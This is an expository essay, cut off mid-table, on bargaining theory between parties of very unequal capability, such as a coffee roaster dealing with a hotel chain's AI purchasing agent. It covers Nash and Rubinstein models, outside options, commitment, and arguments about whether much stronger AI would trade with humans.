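# Bargaining and mutual adaptation between parties of very unequal capability

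## What it means for one party to do all the adapting

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle how to divide the gain. When the same two parties deal with each other many times, each also learns how the other behaves and adjusts to it, which is called co-adaptation. If the parties are roughly equal, one would expect both to adapt somewhat. The outcome is less clear when one party is far more capable, since the weaker one may end up making nearly all the changes.

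Suppose a woman roasts coffee and sells it to a hotel chain that has handed its purchasing to an AI agent. Every month she and the agent settle prices, quantities, delivery days and payment terms. The agent uses records of thousands of similar deals to forecast her replies well, but she has no comparable forecast of its replies. After two years she roasts darker, delivers on Tuesdays, invoices in the agent's format and waits longer to be paid, while the agent buys in much the same way as before. She did the adapting, but it doesn't follow that she lost by it, since she may be poorer or may have had the two best years of her working life.

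The roaster's two years are an example of one-directional convergence, in which the weaker party does nearly all the adapting or the outcome is close to what the stronger party would have chosen alone. Here, "stronger" and "weaker" describe only the parties' relative capability, not who gets more.

### Capability, bargaining power and willingness to adapt

It takes one argument to show that the agent gets the better deal because it is smarter, and another to show that she does the adapting because the agent gets the better deal.

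Capability is how well a party can predict, plan and model the other. Bargaining power is the share of the surplus that a party's position lets it obtain. The surplus is what an agreement creates beyond what the two parties would have without it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that capability does not necessarily bring bargaining power. He wrote that intelligence, skill in debate, money and military strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining, and are often disadvantages. For example, a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it, and a government too weak to collect its own taxes may get aid that a competent one would not.

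Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses separate quantities for capability and bargaining power in a formal model of humans and AI. Capability is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources, while bargaining power covers patience, commitment and speed of action. Mohseni assumes that bargaining power grows with capability and does not derive this from the model. The assumption seems safe for speed but is less obvious for commitment since, as Schelling observed, a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as stubborn as someone who really is.

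Willingness to adapt is also separate from skill, since a novice can be unwilling to adapt and an expert willing. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) gave willingness its own parameter, α, when they programmed a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. α is the probability, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), that a person who sees the robot heading for a different goal will switch to that goal.

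Machines also vary in how much they adapt, even when their capability stays fixed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, set to argue the opposite side. By the end, the model's stance had moved an average of 1.190 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers gave the same model the participant's age, occupation, opinions and other personal details, it moved 1.476 points. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to hold an assigned position for as long as it was tenable, and people's opinions shifted toward the model's. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because the first used typed debates on fifty topics and the second used spoken conversations about feminism. The comparison within Jiang and colleagues' experiment is tighter, and there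 the same model conceded more when it had more information about the person.

### Who responds to whom

In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Suppose the agent can order monthly or weekly, and the roaster can roast monthly or weekly. Each cell of the table lists the chain's payoff first and the roaster's second.

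| | She roasts monthly | She roasts weekly |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent orders monthly** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent orders weekly** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The numbers come from Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), and the coffee example only illustrates them. Monthly orders give the chain one point in saved paperwork, whatever the roaster does, and weekly roasting gives it two points in fresher beans. The roaster earns one point when her roasting schedule matches the orders and nothing otherwise.

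If both choose at the same time, the agent does best by ordering monthly, whatever she chooses. She can work that out, and her best response is to roast monthly, so both get 1. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing alone.

Now suppose the agent goes first and signs a contract for weekly orders that it cannot leave, and she sees the contract before she plans her roasting. Her best response is now to roast weekly, which gives the chain 2 and leaves her at 1. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, fixes a strategy and the other, the follower, best-responds to it. Merely announcing the weekly orders would not work because, as Conitzer points out, the leader could always gain an extra point by going back on the announcement, and a follower who foresees this will not change her plan.

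The chain, as leader, can do better still by committing to a lottery. In each period, a random draw decides between weekly orders (51%) and monthly ones (49%), and the roaster has to plan her roasting before the draw. Weekly roasting earns her 0.51 on average and monthly roasting 0.49, so she roasts weekly. The chain averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and it can get as close to 2.5 as it likes by moving the odds toward even. The lottery cuts her payoff by about half. She also did all the adapting under the firm contract, but that did not reduce her payoff, so knowing which side adapts is not enough to determine what that side gets.

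### Two measures of direction

One way to measure the direction of adaptation is by each party's share of the total movement. Suppose the roaster asks for payment within 20 days, the agent opens at 80, and they settle on 70. The roaster has moved 50 of the 60 days between their opening positions, or 83%, and the agent has moved 10, or 17%.

Parties often move toward each other without meeting. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018) measured this partial movement by dividing the distance a person moved toward a partner by the initial distance between them. Their participants marked where they had seen a dot on a screen, saw a partner's estimate, and could then revise their own to anywhere between the two. In the first experiment they moved 0.36 of the way on average, and further for partners who had moved toward them. That reciprocity disappeared when participants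 believed the partner was a computer, though an algorithm produced the partner's answers every time. Yet they moved further overall toward the supposed computer (0.42 of the way) than toward the supposed human (0.34).

Measuring each side's share of the movement also requires a baseline, because people change their answers for many reasons. In Jiang and colleagues' standard debates, the people moved 0.869 points and the model moved 1.190, so the people's share was 42%. But participants who had no debate, and only read a statement of the opposing view with the option of searching the web, moved 0.747 points. Subtracting that from the people's movement lowers their share to about 9%. This figure is rough because subtracting averages of absolute changes doesn't isolate the debate's effect exactly, but the correction is plainly large.

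Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, studied stories that people and language models wrote in alternating turns. Such stories have no ready-made scale for measuring adaptation, so the researchers used another language model to compute how much each turn made the next one easier to predict. A human turn cut the unpredictability of the model's next turn by 30.0%, while a model's turn cut that of the human's next turn by 12.0%. So the model took up more of its partner's material than the person did. Part of this difference comes from how language models write in general, since the figure was 38.4% when two models wrote together and 17.2% when two people did.

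The other measure is payoff, or how close the outcome is to each side's own optimum. In the ordering game, the worst payoff is 0 for either side, and the best is 3 for the chain and 1 for the roaster. The Nash equilibrium gives the chain 33% of its best payoff and the roaster 100% of hers. The weekly contract gives the chain 67% and the roaster 100%, and the lottery gives the chain 83% and the roaster 51%.

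This measure doesn't depend on who changed, but it does require knowing each side's true optimum, which bargainers have reasons to hide. If the chain never wanted more than 70 days to pay, and 80 was only an opening bid, then the agent made 17% of the movement without conceding anything.

### Moving all the way and gaining

When a student gives up a clumsy method of long division for the teacher's better one, the student does all the adapting. The student benefits from the change, and nobody would call it exploitation.

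Professional Go players are in the student's position, on a larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a top player, and professionals have since made such engines part of their daily training. The strongest engines learned by playing themselves, so humans do nearly all the adapting. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) compared professional games from 1980 to 2026 and found that players now keep more unsettled, interdependent positions open across the board, which brings them closer to the engines. This rise began after 2008, before AlphaGo. In simpler habits, such as how far each move lands from the last, professionals have not moved toward the tournament engines at all.

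Adapting to the machines seems to have helped human players. Choi and colleagues, whose work *Computers and chess masters* cites, found that the quality of Go players' decisions was fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Shin and colleagues provide better evidence that the engine was the cause, because they found no significant improvement among players in the Korean army without access to it. In the chess experiment in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and all four improved on their baseline. The sample was small, but players this strong had little room to improve.

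The outcome can be worse even when the stronger party does the adapting. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiment, participants picked which of two bottles the robot should clear first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. When the robot simply followed the joystick, 15 of 17 people steered it to the worse bottle in every trial. When the robot pushed toward the better bottle but yielded to people who resisted, 9 of 16 chose the better one in the last trial. Their choice counted as a gain because the researchers had decided in advance which bottle was better. Outside a laboratory, the party who vouches for a method often profits when the other adopts it.

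### When it is a harm

The party that adapts more can also benefit less. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some of them wrote with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept or reject but not customise. The suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. The Indians gave up more of their own style and wrote more like Americans, even describing their own food and festivals as an outsider would.

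Still, the Indian writers did gain speed. Whether they are better off depends on how much they valued the style they lost, which words per minute doesn't measure. Individuals may also gain while the group loses variety. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work linking AI exposure in board games to better moves but also to convergence on fewer patterns.

Harm also has to be measured against a baseline. Mohseni uses the no-interaction baseline, which is how each party would have fared if the two had never met. This can differ from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if their talks fail. Suppose the roaster used to earn 100 a day from local cafés. The hotel chain arrives and can undercut her with those cafés, so she would earn only 60 if she refused its terms. She accepts a deal worth 75. Both sides prefer the deal to no deal, and nobody forced her to accept it, but she is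 25 a day worse off than if the chain had never come to town.

By that standard, one-directional convergence harms the weaker party if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without the relationship, even if she adapted willingly. The standard is low, since a roaster who ends up at 101 while the chain gains thousands counts as unharmed. Mohseni grants that a standard of fair division would lead to different judgments of some outcomes.

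The answer can also change over time, because some gains last only as long as the stronger party stays. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants did clearly better at a game scored in discs while they had AI help. In later rounds without it, they held 0.25 more discs per game than the baseline group, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), but they rated their own success higher than the baseline group did. Unlike the grandmasters, who learned a method they could keep using, these participants had mostly relied on a partner. Someone who does that for long enough has less skill of their own to use in the next negotiation.

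Effects of this kind show up only over repeated dealings, and researchers have seldom looked for them. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI working together, and only 11 followed the partners beyond a single episode. Across all 50, only the human adapted in 12, only the AI in 8, both in 7, and neither in 23.

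## What decides who gets how much in a bargain

The coffee roaster accepted a deal worth 75 a day because she would have had only 60 without it. That explains why she signed, but not why she got 75 rather than 65 or 100. Economists' answers to that question come mostly from two models, John Nash's from 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982.

### Nash's product of gains

Nash's model predicts the result of a bargain without describing the haggling. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it gets if the talks fail. The predicted deal is the one with the largest product of the two gains. Nash derived this rule from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating identical parties identically.

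Suppose the deal earns the roaster and the hotel chain a total of 150 a day. If talks failed, she would have 60 and the chain 30, so the surplus is 60. An even split gives each side a gain of 30, and the product of those gains, 900, is the highest possible. Gains of 45 and 15, for example, have a product of only 675. Nash's rule therefore gives the roaster 90 and the chain 60.

She got 75, however. To allow for lopsided results like this, economists raise each gain to a power, called a weight, before multiplying:

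(chain's payoff − 30)^w × (roaster's payoff − 60)^(1 − w)

If each side values each extra unit of money as much as the last, the product is largest when the chain gets the fraction w of the surplus and the roaster gets the rest. With w = 3/4, the chain gains 45 and the roaster gains 15. Both end up with 75, although the chain gains three times as much from the deal.

The weighted formula is more useful for calculating the value of a fallback than for explaining the weight. Suppose the local cafés recover and the roaster can now make 80 without the chain. Her payoff rises from 90 to 100 with equal weights and from 75 to 90 with w = 3/4, so a better fallback helps her more when she has little bargaining power. But the 3/4 was inferred from her payoff, and a different payoff would have given a different weight.

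Fear of risk can lower a party's share, as Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. The more risk-averse side is keener to avoid a breakdown, and the other side can use that to get a larger share. We can calculate the size of the effect by computing Nash's product from how much each side values money. Suppose the chain and the roaster are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The chain values money in proportion to the amount, while four times as much money is worth only twice as much to the roaster. The product is then largest when the chain takes 67 and the roaster takes 33.

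### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In Rubinstein's model of haggling, the parties take turns proposing how to divide the surplus, and both lose something when agreement is delayed. Osborne (2018) builds up to the model in *ECO2030*, a lecture course at the University of Toronto, using shorter games that show how much the rules matter.

In the shortest game, the chain makes one offer, and if the roaster refuses, both get nothing. Any amount is better for her than nothing, so the chain can take the whole surplus. If she can make one counter-offer before the talks end, and neither side loses anything by waiting, she refuses the chain's offer and then takes the whole surplus herself.

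Usually a payoff is worth less if it comes later. A discount factor, written δ, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. If the roaster's δ is 0.8, getting 100 one round later is worth 80 to her today. In the two-round game she could get everything in round two, which is worth 80% of the surplus to her now, so the chain has to offer her 80% at the start and keeps 20%.

With no last round, neither side has a final offer to exploit. Call the chain's share x when it makes the proposal. When the roaster proposes, she has to offer the chain only enough to make it indifferent to waiting, which is δ₁x, where δ₁ is the chain's discount factor. That leaves her 1 − δ₁x. Now go back to the chain's own proposal. It has to offer her what that future share is worth to her today, so

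1 − x = δ₂(1 − δ₁x)

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the chain's discount factor is 0.9 and the roaster's is 0.8, then x = 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. If they swap discount factors, x = 0.1 / 0.28, or about 36%. The table also includes the cases in which the roaster makes the first offer.

| First offer | More patient side | Chain's share | Roaster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
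| Chain | Chain | 71% | 29% |
| Chain | Roaster | 36% | 64% |
| Roaster | Chain | 64% | 36% |
| Roaster | Roaster | 29% | 71% |

In this example, making the first offer raises a side's share by 7 percentage points, and being the more patient side raises it by 36. The first-offer advantage shrinks as the offers come faster. If the parties could answer each other almost instantly, while each still lost as much per day of delay as before, the more patient side would get 68% whoever started. In that limit, each side's share is the other side's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates. That 68% would also be the patient side's weight in Nash's formula, so Rubinstein's model gives at least one reason why a weight might differ from a half.

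In both models the parties agree at once, and delay matters only because each side knows how much waiting would hurt the other. Muthoo extends the idea to any loss from haggling. A union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a firm with full warehouses. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before facing the miners' union. A party's inside option is what it receives while the talks continue. For the roaster, this might be the income from café customers she keeps serving while she and the chain negotiate.

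### When an alternative is worth having

An outside option is what a party can get by leaving to deal with somebody else. It often should not be treated as the disagreement point in Nash's formula, where any improvement would help that party. Muthoo shows why, using the sale of a house.

Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. They are equally patient, so they settle on £60,000. If another buyer makes Aruna a firm offer of £59,000, Mohan can ignore it, because she would lose £1,000 by taking it instead of his £60,000. The price would rise to £64,500 only if the offer became her disagreement point and they split the difference between it and Mohan's £70,000 limit. If the other buyer offered £61,000, Aruna would take it over £60,000, so Mohan would have to match it, but he wouldn't have to go higher.

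Economists call this the outside option principle. The roaster gets 29% of the surplus, so an alternative worth 25% to her doesn't change her share, but one worth 35% raises it to 35%. The chain gets 71%, so only an alternative worth more than that would raise its share. The party with the smaller share can therefore improve its deal with a less valuable alternative.

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared this principle with the usual practice of using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, and found that the principle predicted well by comparison.

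A payoff that a party gets only if the talks break down by chance affects the price differently from an option the party can choose. In another version of Muthoo's example, the housing market might pick up on any day and end the talks. Aruna would then make a profit of £3,000 by selling elsewhere, and Mohan would make £7,000 by buying elsewhere. Together they would make £10,000, compared with £20,000 if they deal with each other. Splitting the extra £10,000 evenly gives a price of £58,000. If Aruna's profit after a breakdown were £8,000, the price would be £60,500. As Osborne explains, a better breakdown payoff always helps, even when it is worse than the deal, because neither side chooses whether the breakdown happens. An option helps only if the party would choose it over the deal. So insurance against a collapse of the talks may be worth more to the roaster than a mediocre second customer.

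The principle also limits what a party can gain from being able to hurt the other. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million dollars. If the policeman reports the theft, the thief loses the money and goes to prison, but the policeman gets nothing. They split the million evenly, however long the prison sentence would be. A longer sentence makes the threat more frightening without giving the policeman any more reason to carry it out. The result would change if the policeman could commit in advance to reporting any thief who didn't pay him more than half.

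These results depend on fine details of the rules. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, notes that the first proposer should get much more if a proposer can also leave after a refusal than if only the responder can leave. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller with two possible buyers. If one buyer values the item at 100 and the other at 60, the principle puts the price at 60 when everyone is very patient. This holds if the players' strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining, but if they can also depend on what happened earlier, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. So the principle is a good guide to which threats are empty, but it doesn't always determine the price.

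### What people do with these incentives

A better fallback gets people a better deal, but the gain is smaller than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), participants bargained repeatedly against changing opponents and responded to changes in either side's disagreement payoff about half as much as predicted. At that rate, with equal weights, the extra 20 from the cafés would raise the roaster's payoff by about 5 instead of 10.

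A preference for equal shares partly decides who gets how much. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, bargain in anonymous pairs over how to divide 150 virtual hens. Each pair had five minutes to chat and trade offers. The two players' farms could differ in the number of eggs each hen laid, the tax on those eggs and the number of hens each player got without a deal. An on-screen simulator showed both players what each would earn from any division.

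In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, the most common result was equal money, and Nash's solution predicted poorly. One reason is that Nash's solution doesn't adjust for how well each side can use what it gets. Suppose two farms are dividing 150 hens, which would lay two eggs each at the first farm and one each at the second, and neither farm gets anything without a deal. Nash's solution gives each farm 75 hens, so the first has 150 eggs to sell and the second has 75. An equal-money split favours the less productive side, giving 50 hens to the first farm and 100 to the second.

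In five of the twelve set-ups, an equal split left one side worse off than having no deal, yet a significant fraction of pairs still agreed to one. Equal splits became rare when one side would lose 62% or more of what it would have had without a deal. The rule that came closest to the agreements on average was to split the money equally unless one side would do better by refusing, in which case that side gets just enough to accept. For two equally patient bargainers, this rule is the outside option principle.

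The same norm may not protect a weaker party outside the experiment. The preference for equal money appeared when experimenters had assigned the farms at random, so nobody had earned the better one, and each side could see exactly what the other would make. The roaster doesn't see the chain's accounts, and the chain's agent need not care about equality.

People also learn from the last bargain. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the results when players had unequal discount factors. A model in which players adjusted short-sightedly from one bargain to the next predicted rather well whether their opening proposals would be above or below the previous agreement. Where that is true, a bad deal also affects the opening proposal in the next bargain.

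### Where capability comes in

Neither Nash's formula nor Rubinstein's has a term for intelligence. In Rubinstein's model, the less patient party gets 36% when it moves first, even if it can forecast every reply. Its skill can change the result only by changing one of the formulas' inputs or breaking one of their assumptions.

Better search is the most direct way. The chain's agent could ask hundreds of roasters for quotes in an afternoon, while the roaster might spend a week finding one more hotel. A quote helps the chain only if it beats what the chain already gets from her, but getting hundreds of quotes makes that more likely.

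Patience is less closely tied to capability. Muthoo links it to wealth, because poor people and countries are usually more eager to settle, and therefore expects rich countries to do better in trade talks. A capable party is often rich as well. But capability can also make a party less patient, because it may have more valuable things to do than haggle. Savings and urgency matter too. For example, a roaster with savings can be more patient than a hotel that runs out of coffee on Friday.

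Both sides need some skill to bargain at all. Rubinstein's result requires each of them to work out what waiting is worth and to make a counter-offer when they dislike an offer. Muthoo suggests that education may help married women bargain with their husbands partly by giving them the confidence to make proposals, whereas women without it are more likely to accept almost anything. Someone who never makes a counter-offer is in effect playing the one-round game, in which the other side takes everything. In this model, once the weaker party can counter effectively, the other side gains nothing from further skill.

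Information probably gives the stronger party its largest advantage. In the basic versions of both models, everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Suppose instead that the chain values a shipment at 100 and makes a single offer, knowing only that the roaster's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The chain's best offer is 70. She accepts three times in four, and the chain makes 22.5 on average. If her minimum is 60, she makes 10.

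Now suppose that the agent can predict her minimum exactly. If her minimum is 60, it offers 60 and she makes nothing. The chain's average profit rises from 22.5 to 40, while hers falls from 11.25 to zero. The total gain rises from 33.75 to 40 because all the worthwhile deals now go through, including the quarter that used to fail. To take the whole gain, however, the chain needs the power to make a final offer as well as the prediction. If she could make counter-offers, the two would be back in Rubinstein's model, where the split depends on how patient each side is, even though the chain knew her minimum.

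Mohseni assumes that bargaining power grows with capability, but whether it does depends on what the capability lets an agent do. An agent that can find better suppliers or learn the roaster's minimum price may well get a larger share, while one that is only better at arithmetic may not.

### When the stronger party needs no bargain

All of this applies only if the stronger party wants an agreement. If it can take the whole 150 without one, then its disagreement payoff is 150. That leaves no surplus to divide, so the bargaining weights make no difference.

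In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. People are therefore roughly equal, more in the danger they pose to each other than in talent, and this is part of why everyone has a reason to make peace. The strong have to bargain because they too can be killed. Hobbes treated God differently, basing God's right to rule on irresistible power and not on anyone's consent.

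In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considered what would happen without that danger. He thought that the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and lapse where they have no use. People with unlimited goods would not need property, and the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them. He then imagined creatures living among us who could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Kindness would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will. Hume thought society requires some equality, so our dealings with them would not count as society. We would have "absolute command", and they could only obey. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes this relationship in social terms, such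 as command, obedience and possession, even though he denies that it is a society.

Hume's examples give little reason to rely on the stronger party's kindness. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in this position and throw off the restraints "of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" matters because a party can act on a belief in its complete superiority even if the belief is false. Hume also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. He thought men together had enough force to keep this up, but women could commonly break the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. So even overwhelming strength may not last if it depends on many people staying united.

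In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people. His theory is in some ways favorable to weaker parties. Nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by worsening someone else's position, so plunder can't count toward a party's disagreement point. And in a simple division of money, his rule splits the surplus equally, however clever either side is.

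But the rule divides only what cooperation produces, so someone who can contribute nothing gets nothing. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. Many philosophers reject the theory for this reason, because a severely disabled child plainly has claims on other people that don't depend on what the child can offer them. A defender can answer that the theory covers only what self-interest supports, and that we may owe the child something on other grounds. That answer may save the theory, but the child's claims would then rest entirely on those other grounds.

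### Trade with someone who is worse at everything

The usual reply to these worries is that a party almost always has something to offer. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage (1817), two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose the stronger party can make 100 units of good A or 50 of good B in an hour, and the weaker party can make 2 A or 4 B. The stronger party is 50 times as productive at A and 12.5 times as productive at B. But it gives up 2 A for each B it makes, while the weaker party gives up only half an A.

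The weaker party spends an hour making 4 B and trades them for 4 A. It could have made only 2 A in that hour, so it is 2 A better off. The stronger party would have had to give up 8 A to make those 4 B itself, so it is 4 A better off. The surplus is 6 A, and the parties bargain over how to divide it. Trading the 4 B for anything from 2 to 8 A leaves neither side worse off than producing alone.

The argument is sound, but it leaves out the effort of making a deal. Suppose the stronger party has to spend 5 A worth of effort on explaining what it wants, checking the goods and arranging payment. It gains only 4 A from the trade, so it stops trading at that price. The weaker party could keep the trade going by accepting less than 3 A for its hour's work, which is little more than the 2 A it could make alone. If the effort rises above 6 A, no price will leave both parties better off.

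Growing capability can make this problem worse. At 100 A an hour, dealing costs of 5 A are three minutes of the stronger party's time. Suppose it becomes ten times as productive at both goods. Making 4 B still means giving up 8 A, so the trade still gains it 4 A, but the three minutes are now worth 50 A. The trade is far from worthwhile, even though the comparative advantage hasn't changed. The parties could deal in bulk, since a single contract for 20 hours of work would bring the stronger party 80 A for the same three minutes. Or the weaker party could take over the explaining and checking, so it would again be the one adapting.

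The argument's other gap is its assumption that each side keeps what it has. Suppose the weaker party's work uses land and electricity that the stronger party could use to make an extra 10 A an hour. Trading brings the stronger party 4 A an hour, or 6 A at the lowest price the weaker party would accept. Taking the land and electricity brings 10 A, minus whatever the stronger party loses through resistance, courts or a damaged reputation. Hume's creatures could inflict no such loss, but where the loss exceeds 6 A an hour, the stronger party does better by trading at the original price.

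The weaker party can also gain from every trade and still be worse off than before the two met, like the roaster, who used to earn 100 a day.

### The dispute about ants

People who hope that advanced AI would trade with humans often hear that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argued that this reply misunderstands why humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops or mending things in places too small for a hand. Grace estimated that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. They could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour.

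Grace argues that theft can't replace this trade. People can kill ants and take their dirt and crumbs, but they can't get a pipe cleaned that way. Communication is the obstacle to trading with ants, since we can't explain the job or the reward to them, and an ant may not be able to remember a commitment it made five minutes ago. AI systems can communicate with people, so the comparison with ants fails on the most important point.

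Grace's argument refutes the claim that great superiority by itself rules out trade, but it is a weaker reason to expect good treatment. Hume's creatures could reason and obey orders, so they could presumably communicate, yet their masters commanded them without paying them. Anyone who can understand an offer can also understand a threat, and so can be forced to provide even services, which nobody can seize from an ant.

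One of Grace's own examples is like this. If we could tell ants that we would spare them in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain, since we would save the effort of killing them. The ants would be better off than if we killed them, but worse off than if nobody had built a house on their land, because they would have lost their home and got nothing for it.

Grace concedes that the comparison is also too favourable to humans in one way. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people do. Grace replies that this could come well after AI becomes very powerful, and that people might have niche uses for a while. Trade can also continue when one party is worse at everything, because of comparative advantage. The harder questions are whether human work would be worth the trouble of arranging it, and whether it would be worth more than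 the land and energy that people use. On the first, Grace argues that even simple messages would allow useful trades, but the essay gives no estimate of how much time and effort dealing with people would take a much faster party, or of how much people's resources would be worth to it.

Grace suggests that we might offer the ants a plate of honey in the garden if they all left the house. But once they had left, we would have what we wanted, and the ants could not make us put out the honey.

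## How a weaker party can gain by committing first

The ants could leave the house more safely if we could bind ourselves to putting out the honey. A commitment fixes a party's future behaviour, so the other side has to take it as given. That commitment would help the ants, but a party can also commit to get better terms for itself. Schelling treated bargaining power largely as the ability to make this second kind of commitment.

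In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. Any price in between suits both, so each has a reason to hold out for a better one. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. Once the seller sees this, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

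The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. As long as he could pay more, the seller could hold out for a higher price, which is why Schelling wrote that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The seller can respond by offering the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave that person with nothing. So the bet works best if the third person is hard to reach.

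### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a version in which lack of ability, instead of a missing steering wheel, commits a player. Two players receive a large number, and each can either factor it (find the smaller numbers that multiply to give it) or leave that to the other. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

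| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 factors** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 doesn't** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If both players can factor, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one player factors and the other gets a payoff of 3. In the third, each factors with probability 11/13 and gets an average payoff of 1.

Now suppose that only Player 2, who has a quantum computer, can factor the number. Player 2 gets 1 by factoring and loses 10 by refusing, so Player 2 factors and Player 1 gets 3. If Player 1 also had a quantum computer, the two equilibria in which Player 1 gets only 1 would return. Seeman concludes that Player 1 would turn down a quantum computer even if it were free.

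That conclusion depends on comparing the worst equilibrium before and after the upgrade, because the equilibrium in which Player 1 gets 3 still exists afterwards. But in another of Seeman's games, the loss is certain. A subsidy for one of Player 1's actions makes that action best whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 then no longer has to accommodate Player 1, and Player 1's payoff in the only equilibrium falls from 3 to 0.

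### The tyranny of the weak

In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied the same kind of advantage in infinitely repeated two-player games. One player can use any strategy, while the other can use only connected finite automata.

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends only on the current one and on what the other player just did. The current state is the machine's only memory of the past. This severely limits the strategies it can play, since even short games allow an enormous number. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, notes that writing down the number of strategies in a hundred-round game with two actions per player would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

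An automaton is connected if the other player's moves can take it from any state to any other. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, gives an example of a two-state automaton that isn't connected. It plays one action until the other player deviates, then switches to a different action forever.

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies "vengeful" and explain why Gilboa and Samet had to exclude them. The unlimited player doesn't know which machine it faces, so it has to experiment. But one vengeful machine may forever punish a move that another requires, so no single strategy is best against both. The unlimited player can undo any mistake against a connected machine.

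Payoffs in this model are averages over infinitely many rounds, so a finite period of learning does not lower them. The unlimited player could first assume that the machine has at most two states, experiment until it can predict any machine of that size, and then play the best response for a long time. Next it could allow for three states, then four, using a shrinking share of the rounds for experiments. Once it has allowed for enough states, its predictions are right. Learning the machine and best-responding to it is a dominant strategy, meaning no other strategy does better against any of the machines.

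The weaker player can anticipate that her more capable opponent will end up best-responding to whatever machine she picks, so she can pick the one whose best response suits her. This makes her the leader of a Stackelberg game, and her opponent adapts to her. Gilboa and Samet describe this as blackmail.

Suppose every month the hotel chain pays on time or late, and the roaster sends good beans or cheap ones. Neither sees the other's choice until the month ends. The chain's payoff is listed first. The numbers are the ones Fortnow and Whang use for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side always gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

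| | She sends good beans | She sends cheap beans |
|---|---|---|
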